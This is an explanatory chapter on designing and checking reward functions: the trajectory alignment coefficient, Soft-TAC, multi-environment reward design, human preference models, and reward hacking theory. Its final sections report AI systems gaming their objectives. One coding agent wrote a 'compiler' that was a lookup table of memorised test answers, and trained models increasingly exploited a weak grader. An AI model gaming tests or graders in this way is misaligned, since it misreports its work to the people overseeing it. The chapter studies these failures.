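The formula covers every pair of trajectories the person compared. P is the number of pairs the reward function and the person rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ordering. Like τ, the score runs from −1 (every pair reversed) to 1 (complete agreement).

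The table applies the formula to the passenger who prefers trip A to B and B to C.

| Weights for a minute, a dollar and a hard brake | Returns of A, B and C | Pairs that agree, disagree, tie | TAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | −41, −40, −38 | 0, 3, 0 | −1 |
| 1, 2, 2 | −52, −55, −54 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.33 |
| 1, 1.25, 2 | −44.5, −44.5, −46.5 | 2, 0, 1 | 0.82 |
| 1, 2, 3 | −53, −56, −60 | 3, 0, 0 | 1 |

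Equal weights produce the worst possible score. In the third row, A and B tie although the passenger prefers A, so the score is 2/√(3 × 2), or 0.82. A tie therefore lowers the score less than a reversal does.

The passenger doesn't have to rank everything. Suppose they also say they prefer A to D (20 minutes, 16 dollars and one hard brake) but don't compare D with B or C. TAC then uses four pairs. Weights of 1, 1.5 and 2 match the first three but put D ahead of A, so the score is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5.

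People can also rank gambles, which TAC compares by expected return. In the earlier driving example, the returns were 10 for a safe arrival, 4 for the gamble with a 10% risk of a crash, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Most people would put a safe arrival first, then staying parked, then the gamble, then the crash. The reward function agrees with this ranking on five of the six pairs and reverses the gamble and staying parked, so the score is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. With a crash return of −100, the gamble's expected return falls to −1, below that of staying parked, and the score rises to 1.

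The reward that scores 0.67 fails on only one pair, but that pair is the choice between staying parked and driving with a 10% risk of a crash. TAC counts every pair equally, so designers need to look at which pairs fail as well as how many.

### Changes that leave the score alone

A good score should stay the same when a change to the reward function doesn't affect the ordering. For example, doubling all the weights reverses no pairs, so it leaves TAC unchanged.

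The reward's ordering of trajectories also stays the same under the safe form of shaping that Ng, Harada and Russell proposed, if the trajectories share a starting state. With discount factor γ, the shaping adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) on the first step, γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) on the second, and so on. Each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, which leaves only −Φ(s₀), so every trajectory from the same starting state loses the same amount.

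Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping is not guaranteed to preserve the order of trajectories with different starts. Suppose a trip from home has a return of −53 and a trip from the office has −56. If the potential is 10 at home and 0 at the office, shaping changes the returns to −63 and −56, which reverses their order. A designer who compares trips from different places should therefore calculate TAC before adding any shaping.

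The proofs also cover adding a constant to every step, but they assume tasks that never end. Adding a constant isn't safe for car trips, because they end at different times. Adding the earlier example's penalty of one point a minute to weights of 1, 2 and 3 lowers TAC from 1 to −0.33.

The choice of trajectories matters as much as the formula. If every test trip uses the same quiet road, the score can't reflect how the reward function values motorway driving. Muslimani and colleagues recommend trajectories with clearly different behaviour, such as those from human demonstrations or from agents partly trained on different reward functions. In the Hungry Thirsty game, scores based on 12 trajectories correlated highly with scores based on 1,200. Twelve trajectories are few enough for a person to rank, although a real task with more features may need more.

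### Two studies with practitioners

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the score helps people choose between reward functions. Their 11 practitioners picked the better function 65% of the time without the score, 93% when they could see each function's TAC, and 95% when they also had a chart comparing the rankings. On average, they rated their workload at about 1.9 on a seven-point scale with either version, compared with 3.2 without the score. The chart added little accuracy, but 73% of the participants liked that version best. One of them explained that it showed which trajectories were out of order.

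TAC was an unusually reliable guide to the better reward function in this setup because the researchers used the game's own score both to produce the expert's ranking and to decide which reward function had trained the better agent. Any mistakes in a real expert's ranking would carry over into TAC.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* reports a harder test, in which 11 other practitioners had to tune eight weights themselves in a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft between two flags. One of the researchers, acting as the expert, chose the better video clip in each of 148 pairs, and the participants saw 15 of those pairs. After every adjustment, all the participants could see the returns of both trajectories in each pair. Six of the 11 also saw the TAC.

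The researchers then trained agents on each person's final weights. Agents from the group with TAC landed on the pad in an average of 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the group without it. People with TAC also reported a workload about 30% lower, but they still made an average of 44 adjustments, compared with 50 in the other group.

| Group | TAC of final weights | Landings on the pad | Adjustments |
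|---|---|---|---|
| With TAC | 0.81 | 99% | 89 |
| With TAC | 0.76 | 100% | 80 |
| With TAC | 0.75 | 60% | 19 |
| With TAC | 0.73 | 17% | 55 |
| With TAC | 0.62 | 100% | 5 |
| With TAC | 0.42 | 0% | 16 |
| Without TAC | 0.68 | 0% | 8 |
| Without TAC | 0.64 | 99% | 86 |
| Without TAC | 0.61 | 0% | 21 |
| Without TAC | 0.41 | 0% | 54 |
| Without TAC | 0.24 | 0% | 79 |

One person made all of the successful landings in the group without TAC. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but the groups had five and six people, so a single extra success or failure could have changed that.

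TAC also predicted landings only loosely. Agents trained with one person's weights, which scored 0.68, never landed on the pad, while agents trained with another's, which scored 0.62, always did. Both people had chosen the same weights for distance, leg contact, crashing and landing safely, but the first person had also set a larger penalty for tilting and a penalty of 0.1 for each step with an engine on. Firing one engine for 100 steps therefore lost as much reward as a crash, which may have discouraged careful landings.

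Neither study included non-experts. All 11 people in the first had done research on reinforcement learning, and everyone in the second used it in academic or professional work. A passenger could supply the ranking that TAC requires, but these studies don't show whether a passenger could use the score to tune eight weights.

### Soft-TAC: training on the score directly

Since people needed so many adjustments, the researchers also had software find the weights. TAC itself is unsuitable for this. A small change in the weights usually reverses no pairs, so the score stays the same and the software can't tell which direction is better. Soft-TAC replaces the all-or-nothing result for each pair with a smooth one:

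Soft-TAC = average of y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

Here G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories, and y is 1 if the person prefers the first and −1 if they prefer the second. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, and α controls its steepness. As α grows, each pair contributes almost exactly 1 or −1, so Soft-TAC approaches TAC. Training minimises the loss 1 − Soft-TAC.

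In this example, the passenger prefers A to B and α = 1. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, A's return is 3 higher than B's and the pair contributes 0.995. With weights of 1, 1.5 and 2, A's return is 1 higher and the pair contributes 0.76. With equal weights, A's return is 1 lower and the pair contributes −0.76.

Soft-TAC differs from the Bradley–Terry loss mainly in how it treats answers that strongly contradict the current weights. If the rejected trajectory scores 10 points higher than the preferred one, the Bradley–Terry loss for that pair is about 10, and a 20-point lead gives a loss of about 20, so one such answer can change the weights a lot. Soft-TAC's loss for a pair never exceeds 2, and near that limit a small change in the weights barely changes the loss, so the answer has little effect on training.

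The paper illustrates this with five items that have a single feature, with values from 0 to 4. In four answers, the item with the higher value is preferred, but in a fifth, 2 is mistakenly preferred over 4. Under Bradley–Terry, the effects of the mistake and the four correct answers cancel out at a weight of about 0.5. With Soft-TAC, the weight reached 2.3 by the end of training. Both weights are positive, so both rank the items correctly.

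The size of one weight matters when the others are fixed. In one study, software learned the weight on track progress for a Gran Turismo agent from 1,429 comparisons that favoured shorter lap times. The weight was 0.5 with Bradley–Terry and 7.0 with Soft-TAC. Agents trained on these rewards averaged laps of 278 and 271 seconds respectively, compared with 276 for the game's default reward.

The results on other tasks were less clear. In the lunar lander task, agents landed on the pad in 70% of attempts with Soft-TAC and 50% with Bradley–Terry, but the difference wasn't significant. Agents trained on the default reward landed on the pad in every attempt. The researchers also used ratings from six people who had watched a simulated hopping robot. Agents scored 1,011 with Soft-TAC and 991 with Bradley–Terry, compared with 2,540 for agents trained on the true reward.

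In theory, if the answers contain no errors and at least one available reward function matches them all, the rewards with the lowest loss are exactly the human-aligned ones as α grows without limit. Random errors don't change which reward is best, as long as each answer is more likely to be right than wrong. The experiments used α = 1, so these guarantees don't strictly apply to them.

Ignoring an answer helps if the answer is a mistake, but the answer may be correct. Soft-TAC discounts answers like that of a passenger who refuses an apparently excellent trip because it passes a school. After training, the designer should therefore review the answers that still disagree with the reward before dismissing them as errors.

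### Finding the cause of a mismatch

For a linear reward, each of the person's answers is an inequality that the weights must satisfy. Linear programming, which Abel and colleagues used to test whether a matching reward exists, can check whether any weights satisfy all the inequalities. If some do, the designer can make the reward fit the answers by changing its weights, but if none do, the problem is in the features or the answers themselves.

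**No weights fit.** Suppose trip E takes 24 minutes, costs 10 dollars and has one hard brake, but passes a school. The passenger prefers trip A, which differs on the three features only in taking 30 minutes. Weights can match this answer only by treating a longer trip as better. The software could choose such weights and still satisfy the passenger's other answers, so the designer should also require that more time, money or hard braking always lowers the reward, which leaves no weights that fit.

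Either the answer is wrong or a feature is missing. The designer can find the conflicting answers by removing some until the rest fit, then ask those questions again and ask for the reasons. If the passenger changes their mind, the designer can correct the answer. If they repeat it and mention the school, the designer should add a feature for driving past schools. Sometimes the features are right but need combining, as with the traveller and the suitcase. A few preferences, such as a fixed limit on the overall risk of a crash, will still be impossible to match.

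**If other weights fit the ordering but the current ones don't**, the designer should change the weights. The passenger's preference for A over D requires a dollar to be worth more than 1.67 minutes, so it rules out 1.5 but allows 2.

Weights can fit every comparison used to set them even when the reward is missing an important feature. With eight features and no restrictions on the signs of the weights, some set of weights will match almost any answers to eight comparisons. The designer should therefore keep back some comparisons when setting the weights and use them only for testing.

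**If the returns agree with the ordering on every test pair but the agent behaves badly**, the test set is probably too narrow. Knox and colleagues suggest taking a trajectory with the unwanted behaviour, changing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and calculating both returns. If the original has the higher return, the reward function has a loophole, and the designer can add the two trajectories to the test set as a new pair. Participant P25's reward in the Hungry Thirsty game has such a loophole, because standing at the water and drinking earns more than a trip to the food.

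If the corrected trajectory has the higher return, the reward function ranks that pair correctly, and the agent may not have learned well enough. The designer should leave the main reward function unchanged and check the algorithm, the length of training or any separate shaping reward.

### Designing across several environments

A wider test set often has to include new environments as well as new behaviour. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) describes a common frustration in which a designer corrects a robot's behaviour in one environment and the change breaks it in another. In the paper's method, the designer writes a separate reward function for each environment, and software infers a single one that could explain them all.

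The software can't just average the weights. Suppose a designer tunes the car's weights in a town where every route costs the same. The weight of a dollar has no effect there, so whatever number the designer leaves in that box says nothing about the passenger's preferences. The method therefore looks at the behaviour that the written weights produce. It builds on inverse reward design, a 2017 method that treats a written reward function as evidence of what the designer wants:

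P(written weights | true weights w) ∝ exp(β × G_w)

G_w is the return that candidate weights w give to the trajectory that is best under the written weights. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β represents how reliable the designer is. Candidates become more probable if they explain the designer's chosen behaviour well. The software multiplies the probabilities from all the environments, then plans with the average of the resulting weights.

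Ratner and colleagues recruited people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, so most of them were probably non-experts. Participants set weights with sliders and could watch the result. Thirty people worked on routes across a grid with different terrains, and another 60 worked on a robot arm that had to keep suitable distances from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. On average across the two tasks, writing a separate reward for each environment took 51% less time than writing one reward for all of them, and people found it easier. It also led to 70% less regret in new environments, where regret is the amount of true reward the robot missed.

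The participants had an advantage over a real designer because the researchers showed them the trajectory to produce. They had to find weights for it, but they didn't have to decide what they wanted.

In follow-up studies on the grid, the method worked best when each environment contained three or four of the five terrains. With only two, the trade-offs were simple enough to handle all at once, and with all five, each environment was as complicated as the whole problem. The method saved the most time with five environments. With three, seven or nine, the time saving wasn't significant, but people still found the method easier and produced better rewards with it.

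Someone still has to choose the environments. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, leave this to the software:

1. The designer writes a reward function that works in the environments seen so far.
2. The software works out which candidate rewards are consistent with it.
3. It searches for a new environment in which the designer's next reward would narrow down those candidates the most.
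4. The designer watches the car there and revises the reward.

The current reward tends to fail in the chosen environments. Candidate rewards that have led to the same behaviour so far lead to different behaviour there, so some of them must be wrong. In a simplified driving task with six features, one of these environments was a road with only two other cars, where the current reward caused a crash. A designer who tested only the most crowded roads would have missed the crash. In simulations, the method improved the reward faster than choosing the most crowded environments or random ones.

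He and Dragan also tried the method with 14 robotics experts from their university. The method led to fewer violations of basic rules, such as not colliding or leaving the road, than the other two ways of choosing environments. The environments the experts rated most revealing often involved no violations. In several, the car narrowly avoided a collision, and an automatic search for crashes would not have flagged these near misses.

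A designer can add a feature partway through, but the software then has to reinterpret every earlier reward with the new feature included. The software also has to plan a route for every candidate reward in every environment it considers. This planning is manageable in a simple simulator, but He and Dragan call it intractable if each plan requires training an agent from scratch.

Later methods build on this idea. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) also keeps a probability for every candidate reward, based on the behaviour each one encourages in the training environment. Tung and colleagues' CRED creates new environments too, but it asks people to compare two trajectories, which suits non-experts better than writing another reward function.

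*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single environment can leave the reward ambiguous no matter how much feedback a person gives. Its method picks environments that rule out different sets of reward weights, then picks the feedback to give in each. For the same amount of feedback, this led to less regret in new environments than spreading the feedback evenly.

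With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed the weights more than comparisons did, because each demonstration implies that the chosen action was better than all the alternatives. Comparisons narrowed the weights more than demonstrations did when feedback was unlimited. The method is designed for a teacher who already has a target reward in mind, so a passenger who is still working out their weights couldn't use it directly.

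They could still apply the main finding by judging trips in several places that differ in relevant ways, such as a city with tolls, a motorway and a street with a school.

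## How far can people's comparisons be trusted?

When the passenger says that trip A is better than trip B, the software treats A as having the higher return. That is reasonable for complete trips. But many systems show people short clips to save time, and someone watching a clip may also care about where the car is heading. Answers can also depend on the wording of the question, the range of outcomes offered, and whether people compare two options or rate one at a time.

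### What an answer reports

Suppose a car is five minutes from its destination and loses 1 point for every minute on the road. In one two-minute clip, it drives towards the destination, and in another of the same length, it drives the opposite way. Each clip's total reward, called its partial return, is −2. Someone who judged only by partial return would have no preference, but almost anyone would choose the clip where the car drives towards its destination.

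Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, use a similar example to argue that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best available choices. When chance plays no part, the formula is

Regret = V(start) − (reward in the clip + V(end))

Both clips have a partial return of −2 and start in a state whose value, V, is −5, where V is the reward still to come under the best policy. The car that drives towards its destination ends up three minutes away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The other car ends up seven minutes away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time if it uses partial return, but that 98% will choose the car going the right way if it uses regret.

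The two rules can also rank a pair of clips in opposite orders. In another of the paper's examples, one car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before it crashes. A second car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return, because nothing bad has happened yet. The second has the lower regret if a scrape was the best possible outcome.

Regret also leaves out luck. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 2 dollars and has a 1% chance of paying 100. Buying it loses 1 dollar on average, so the regret is 1 whether or not the ticket wins, but a clip in which it wins has a partial return of 98. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

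If two complete trajectories start in the same state and chance plays no part, partial return and regret always rank them the same way. This problem therefore doesn't affect the passenger's comparisons of whole trips across town. It matters when people see only part of a long task, such as an hour from 20 days of insulin doses.

### Which rule fits people's answers

Knox and colleagues tested the two rules on Mechanical Turk with a game in which a van makes deliveries on a 10-by-10 grid. Each move costs 1 or 2 dollars, depending on the road. Coins add a dollar and roadblocks subtract one. Reaching the destination earns 50 dollars, and hitting a sheep loses 50. Participants learned these amounts, drove the van themselves, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

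Regret predicted the answers better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving a typical answer a probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%, so neither rule predicted individual answers well. Some of the loss was unavoidable because people could also answer "same". The start and end of a clip clearly mattered to people, since among pairs with the same difference in partial return, they tended to favour the clip in which the van's position improved more.

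The researchers also used the regret and partial return rules to learn reward functions from the answers. With about 180 answers or more, both rules always led to near-optimal driving. With 18 to 90 answers, the regret rule did so more often. But the researchers had added a second round of questions to help the partial return rule, which otherwise did worse than a van moving at random.

The participants judged by rewards they had just learned, so the study doesn't show how people express their own preferences. Judging by regret also requires people to recognise the best available choice. A nurse may see that a patient's blood glucose is too low without knowing whether a different dose an hour earlier would have prevented it.

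### When the software assumes the wrong rule

Most reward-learning software is built on the assumption that people judge by partial return. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) worked out that if people actually judge by regret, such software learns each action's advantage, which is the negative of its regret. In the car example, a minute of driving towards the destination gets 0, a minute of standing still gets −1, and a minute of driving the wrong way gets −2.

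If the software learns these numbers exactly, using them as a reward leaves the best policies unchanged, and the agent learns faster because it finds out immediately how good each action is. This may explain why software that assumes partial return often works well.

Marklund and colleagues showed that mistaking the value of a state for its reward is much more harmful than mistaking advantage for reward, because an agent can keep collecting that value by staying in a promising state. Advantage subtracts the value of the starting state, so an agent gains nothing by staying where it is.

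The remaining danger is that people's answers can't determine what constant to add to the reward. If every clip lasts two minutes, adding 1.1 points to every minute adds 2.2 to both clips in a pair, and the predicted answers don't change. But the car now gains 1.1 for a minute in the right direction and loses only 0.9 for a minute in the wrong one. By driving back and forth, it gains 0.2 every two minutes, so the reward gives it no incentive to arrive. A constant that is too low can make an agent end a task that it should continue.

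In 1,080 runs with simulated answers, Knox and colleagues compared agents trained with the learned numbers as their reward to agents that took the action with the highest number. Performance differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers had correctly predicted which method would do better, based on whether an agent could gain reward by going round in a loop.

Including clips that end early, and giving every later step a reward of 0, partly solves this problem. These clips help determine the constant because it no longer adds the same amount to both sides of a comparison. The second round of questions in the delivery game served this purpose.

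### Changing how people answer

Another approach is to change how people answer so that they follow the rule the software assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with the delivery game. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They tested three interventions:

- showing each clip's partial return or regret beside it
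- teaching people to calculate one of these quantities and practise using it, with feedback
- changing only the wording of the question.

The usual question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to judge by partial return, the researchers asked which path had "better immediate outcomes". For regret, they asked which path "reflects better decision-making".

An expanded version of the paper, by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), added two tests. In one, people learned a rule in the delivery game and then applied it to a new game about a spaceship. In the other, the researchers changed the wording in a delivery game with tunnels that sent the van to a random place. This randomness let them separate regret from a third rule, change in expected return, which counts the clip's start and end but includes luck.

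| Intervention | Rule | People with and without it | Answers matching the rule without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | Partial return | 64, 50 | 49% | 75% |
| Showing the quantity | Regret | 65, 50 | 56% | 76% |
| Training | Partial return | 10, 10 | 54% | 76% |
| Training | Regret | 10, 10 | 69% | 75% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10, 10 | 60% | 86% |
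| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10, 10 | 73% | 73% |
| Wording | Partial return | 9, 9 | 55% | 65% |
| Wording | Regret | 9, 9 | 70% | 69% |
| Wording, with chance | Change in expected return | 10, 10 | 68% | 69% |
| Wording, with chance | Regret | 10, 10 | 66% | 61% |

Showing people the quantity worked well, but it isn't practical because it requires the reward function the designer is trying to find. Training is practical, and it increased agreement with partial return by 22 percentage points. It had less effect on agreement with regret, which was already fairly high. Changing the wording increased agreement with partial return by 10 points and did little else.

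Training people to use regret made no difference in the new game, possibly because it was tiring. These people found it harder to concentrate than those trained to use partial return (2.4 versus 1.2 on a seven-point difficulty scale) and felt less able to work out the quantity they had learned.

The percentages are less reliable than they look, because most groups had only nine or ten people and the significance tests counted each answer separately, even though answers from the same person tend to be alike. The researchers also removed 19 of 49 people from the first training test and 33 of 60 from the first wording test for failing checks on whether they had understood the game and were paying attention. A designer who collects comparisons from non-experts will probably need similar checks.

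Closer agreement usually led to better reward functions, but training people to use partial return in the delivery game made the results worse. Most clips in that test had the same length, so even answers that followed the rule perfectly couldn't determine the constant. Adding 50 simulated answers about trips that ended early produced good reward functions much more often.

### Clearing up a misunderstanding or steering the person?

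Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they are trying to change how people turn their wants into answers, not the wants themselves. They also considered whether the interventions had simply taught people more about the game's rewards. If so, the same group's answers should have fitted both rules best. In the main tests, however, each rule best fitted the answers of the group that the researchers had steered towards that rule.

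That is a good reply to the worry about learning the rewards, but it doesn't show whether the interventions change people's preferences. Everyone in the study used rewards they had been given, so their own preferences weren't involved. People trained to use partial return in the delivery game also often disagreed with it, so many of them were evidently following an instruction against their own judgement. When asked how often they agreed that the path with the higher score so far was better, they gave an average of 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for the equivalent question about regret.

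Telling a passenger to judge only what happens in the clip could clear up a misunderstanding, because the software will interpret the answer that way. It would be steering to tell the passenger that comfort shouldn't count. A designer could check for steering by asking about complete trips from the same starting point before and after the training. If chance plays no part, partial return and regret agree on such trips, so training in either rule shouldn't change the answers. If the answers do change, the training may have changed what the passenger wants.

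### Splitting features and changing ranges

Asking people directly for weights causes other problems, which decision analysts have studied since the 1980s. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight three objectives described by different numbers of attributes. The objectives described by more attributes received more weight.

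People also pay too little attention to how much each feature can vary. Suppose trips take between 20 and 40 minutes and cost between 10 and 14 dollars, and the passenger says that time is twice as important as cost. Taken literally, this means that the 20-minute difference matters twice as much as the 4-dollar difference, so a dollar is worth 2.5 minutes. If costs ranged from 10 to 50 dollars and the passenger said the same thing, a dollar would be worth only 0.25 minutes. To keep a dollar worth 2.5 minutes, the passenger would have to say that cost is five times as important as time.

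In an experiment by von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), people didn't adjust their weights enough when the ranges changed. Fischer (1995) found that weights responded better to the ranges when people made explicit trade-offs. This is a reason to ask "ten minutes or ten dollars?" rather than how important time is. But the designer still has to choose the ranges for the comparisons, and someone who sees only expensive trips may come to regard 20 dollars as cheap.

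### Outcomes that could never happen

EARS, the method that learns weights from imagined trajectories, can require people to compare outcomes that could never occur. For example, a health official might have to compare an outcome with strict pandemic rules and many critical cases to one with loose rules and hardly any critical cases.

For a linear reward, it makes no mathematical difference whether the outcomes being compared are possible, and impossible ones can be useful. If strict rules and low case numbers always occur together in real data, only an imagined outcome that has one without the other can show which of them the official cares about.

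But the official may not accept the description as given. If they see many critical cases under strict rules, they might assume that the virus was unusually dangerous and that the rules had prevented something worse. Their answer would then reflect an imagined cause that isn't among the features. They also couldn't judge by regret in such a case, because no decision could have led to the outcome and there is no best alternative to compare it with.

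Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues haven't tested whether people can judge such cases. Until someone does, a designer could include some realistic pairs and check whether the weights learned from imagined pairs predict people's answers to the realistic ones.

### Ratings or choices?

People can also rate clips one at a time. They can then say that two clips are both bad, which a choice between them can't express. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods with 20 non-experts, who trained simulated robots to run, swim or do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes rating one- or two-second clips as good or bad and 30 minutes choosing between pairs of clips, in random order.

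To learn from ratings, the software ranks the clips by predicted return and sets the boundary between ratings to match how often the person gives each one. If someone calls 30% of the clips good, the boundary falls below the top 30%. This accounts for some people being stricter than others.

Participants gave about 14 ratings a minute but made only 8.7 choices. The ratings led to similar or better running and swimming. Participants found rating less demanding and less discouraging than choosing, but they liked the two methods equally. The researchers judged the backflips from videos and preferred those learned from ratings.

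The difference in speed is a weaker guide to how much the software learns than it seems. Each choice involves watching two clips, so people watched more clips per minute when choosing than when rating. A good-or-bad rating also provides a full bit of information only if both answers are equally likely. If nine clips in ten are bad, each rating provides at most 0.47 bits, or about 6.6 bits a minute, compared with up to 8.7 for choices. White and colleagues warn that lopsided ratings can also make learning harder.

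More rating levels can help, up to a point. One of the researchers rated a running robot using between two and eight levels, and three to seven worked better than two or eight. The non-experts used only two, so it is unclear how many levels they could use consistently.

Ratings also lose the order within each level. If the passenger calls trips A and B good and trip C bad, the software learns that both are better than C, but not which of the two the passenger prefers. White and colleagues suggest starting with ratings to find roughly the right behaviour, then using choices to refine it.

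## Why can a reward that passes the test still go wrong?

Even if every answer is reliable, the passenger can only rank the trips somebody shows them. During training, the agent keeps trying new behaviour and moves towards whatever earns the highest return, which may be a trip nobody thought to test.

### A shortcut through a schoolyard

Weights of 1, 2 and 3 rank trips A, B and C as the passenger does, so the reward function has a perfect TAC score. Suppose the car discovers trip F during training, which is fast, cheap and smooth because it cuts through a schoolyard. None of the three features records where the car drives.

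| Trip | Minutes | Dollars | Hard brakes | Total with weights 1, 2, 3 | Passenger's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 1 | 53 | First |
| B | 25 | 14 | 1 | 56 | Second |
| C | 22 | 10 | 6 | 60 | Third |
| F | 15 | 8 | 0 | 31 | Last |

Trip F has the lowest total, so training favours it. Changing the weights can't prevent this, because F beats the other trips on all three features. Shi and Knox suggest using several measurements to make a reward harder to game, but F does well on all of them.

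A test on random trips would probably miss the problem. If one in 10,000 of the untrained car's trips crosses the schoolyard, a test of 500 trips has a 95% chance of including none.

The 500 trajectories that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used to score EARS came from agents training on the true reward, so they may not include behaviour that only the learned reward encourages. The researchers argue that TAC is a strong measure if the trajectories are numerous and diverse enough. Training agents on the learned rewards was too expensive, so it is unknown how well such agents would dose insulin.

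### Low error before training, high error after

Suppose the reward function overvalues every schoolyard trip by 1,000 points and is exactly right about all other trips. If the untrained car takes the schoolyard on one trip in 10,000, the average error on its trips is only 0.1 points. If the trained car always takes the schoolyard, the average error on its trips is 1,000 points.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives a general limit on this kind of error, based on the reward model's error on its training data and how far the trained policy has moved from those data. The limit applies only if everything the policy does could have appeared in the data. If no schoolyard trip could have appeared, a low training error is no evidence that the reward model scores such trips correctly.

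How far the policy moves depends on how strongly training pushes it. Developers of language models often add a penalty for departing from the starting policy. With the usual penalty, the best policy takes each trip with a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(return / β)

where a larger β means a stronger penalty. Suppose the car starts by taking trip A 9,999 times in 10,000 and trip F once. F's return is 22 points higher.

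| β | Share of trips through the schoolyard |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 86% |
| 1 | Almost 100% |

The reward function and its error on the starting trips are the same in all three rows. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore evaluates reward models by giving more weight to errors on the behaviour that training will favour, instead of taking the ordinary average.

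A reward can also rank everything correctly and still be hard to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) compared several reward models by using them to train a small language model. A perfectly accurate one led to worse results than some less accurate ones, because it gave similar rewards to most of the answers the language model was producing. The car would have a similar problem if the rewards for its usual trips differed by only a thousandth of a point.

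### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when it is safe to train on a written reward that differs from the true one. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ and J₂ are the policies' expected returns under the two reward functions. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are unhackable, so switching to a policy with a higher expected return under one never lowers the expected return under the other.

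Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the written reward counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. If the written reward gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable as long as the robot doesn't choose rooms at random. Skipping the kitchen then loses the owner at most one point, and any increase in the written reward gains at least one.

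The written reward is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic 60% of the time and does nothing else. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 50% of the time. The first policy scores higher under the written reward, 0.6 to 0.5, but the owner would prefer the second, 1.5 to 0.6.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every standard environment. If the agent may use any policy, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same expected return. This is because expected return is linear in how often the policy visits each state and action. It is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by its visit frequency. Small changes in the policy can shift these frequencies in any direction the environment allows. Unless one of the two conditions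 holds, some shift raises one return and lowers the other.

This is true of every Markov reward, so replacing the weighted sum with a neural network doesn't avoid the problem. Considering only policies that are nearly the best, or nearly free of randomness, doesn't help either. For a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable reward always exists, but a designer would need to know the true reward to be sure they had found one.

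The theorem shows that a harmful change of policy exists, but not that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts harmless cases as hackable. A reward for washing dishes is hackable if it gives a low return to a policy that solves climate change, but a dishwashing robot is unlikely to find that policy.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) argues that the definition is too strict to be useful and proposes one that starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. The written reward must correlate with the true reward in the situations that this policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs if training on the written reward produces a policy that is worse than the base policy. The paper reports this pattern in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin treatment, and in language-model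 training. In each case, the correlation held under the base policy but broke down after training. A hospital can apply the definition by checking whether the agent does worse than current practice.

### Do more capable agents exploit rewards more?

Recent experiments suggest that more capable models often serve people's real aims better, but they still exploit flaws in what they are told to maximise.

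*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks. The agents could see tests of individual features and revise their code until it passed. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together, as the written instructions required. All the agents passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models had a smaller gap between visible and hidden scores, but none closed it. The 90th-percentile gap across runs grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. Extra rounds of revision didn't reliably shrink the gap.

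One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of memorised answers to the tests. That agent clearly gamed the tests, but some of the gap may reflect a lack of skill, because a weak model can fail to make features work together even when it isn't exploiting anything.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more direct test. Researchers trained models of three sizes using a weak language model as the grader, and a panel of stronger models checked the grades. The larger models earned higher scores from the panel, but they did not exploit the weak grader any less. At all three sizes, the rate of undeserved credit started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points during training.

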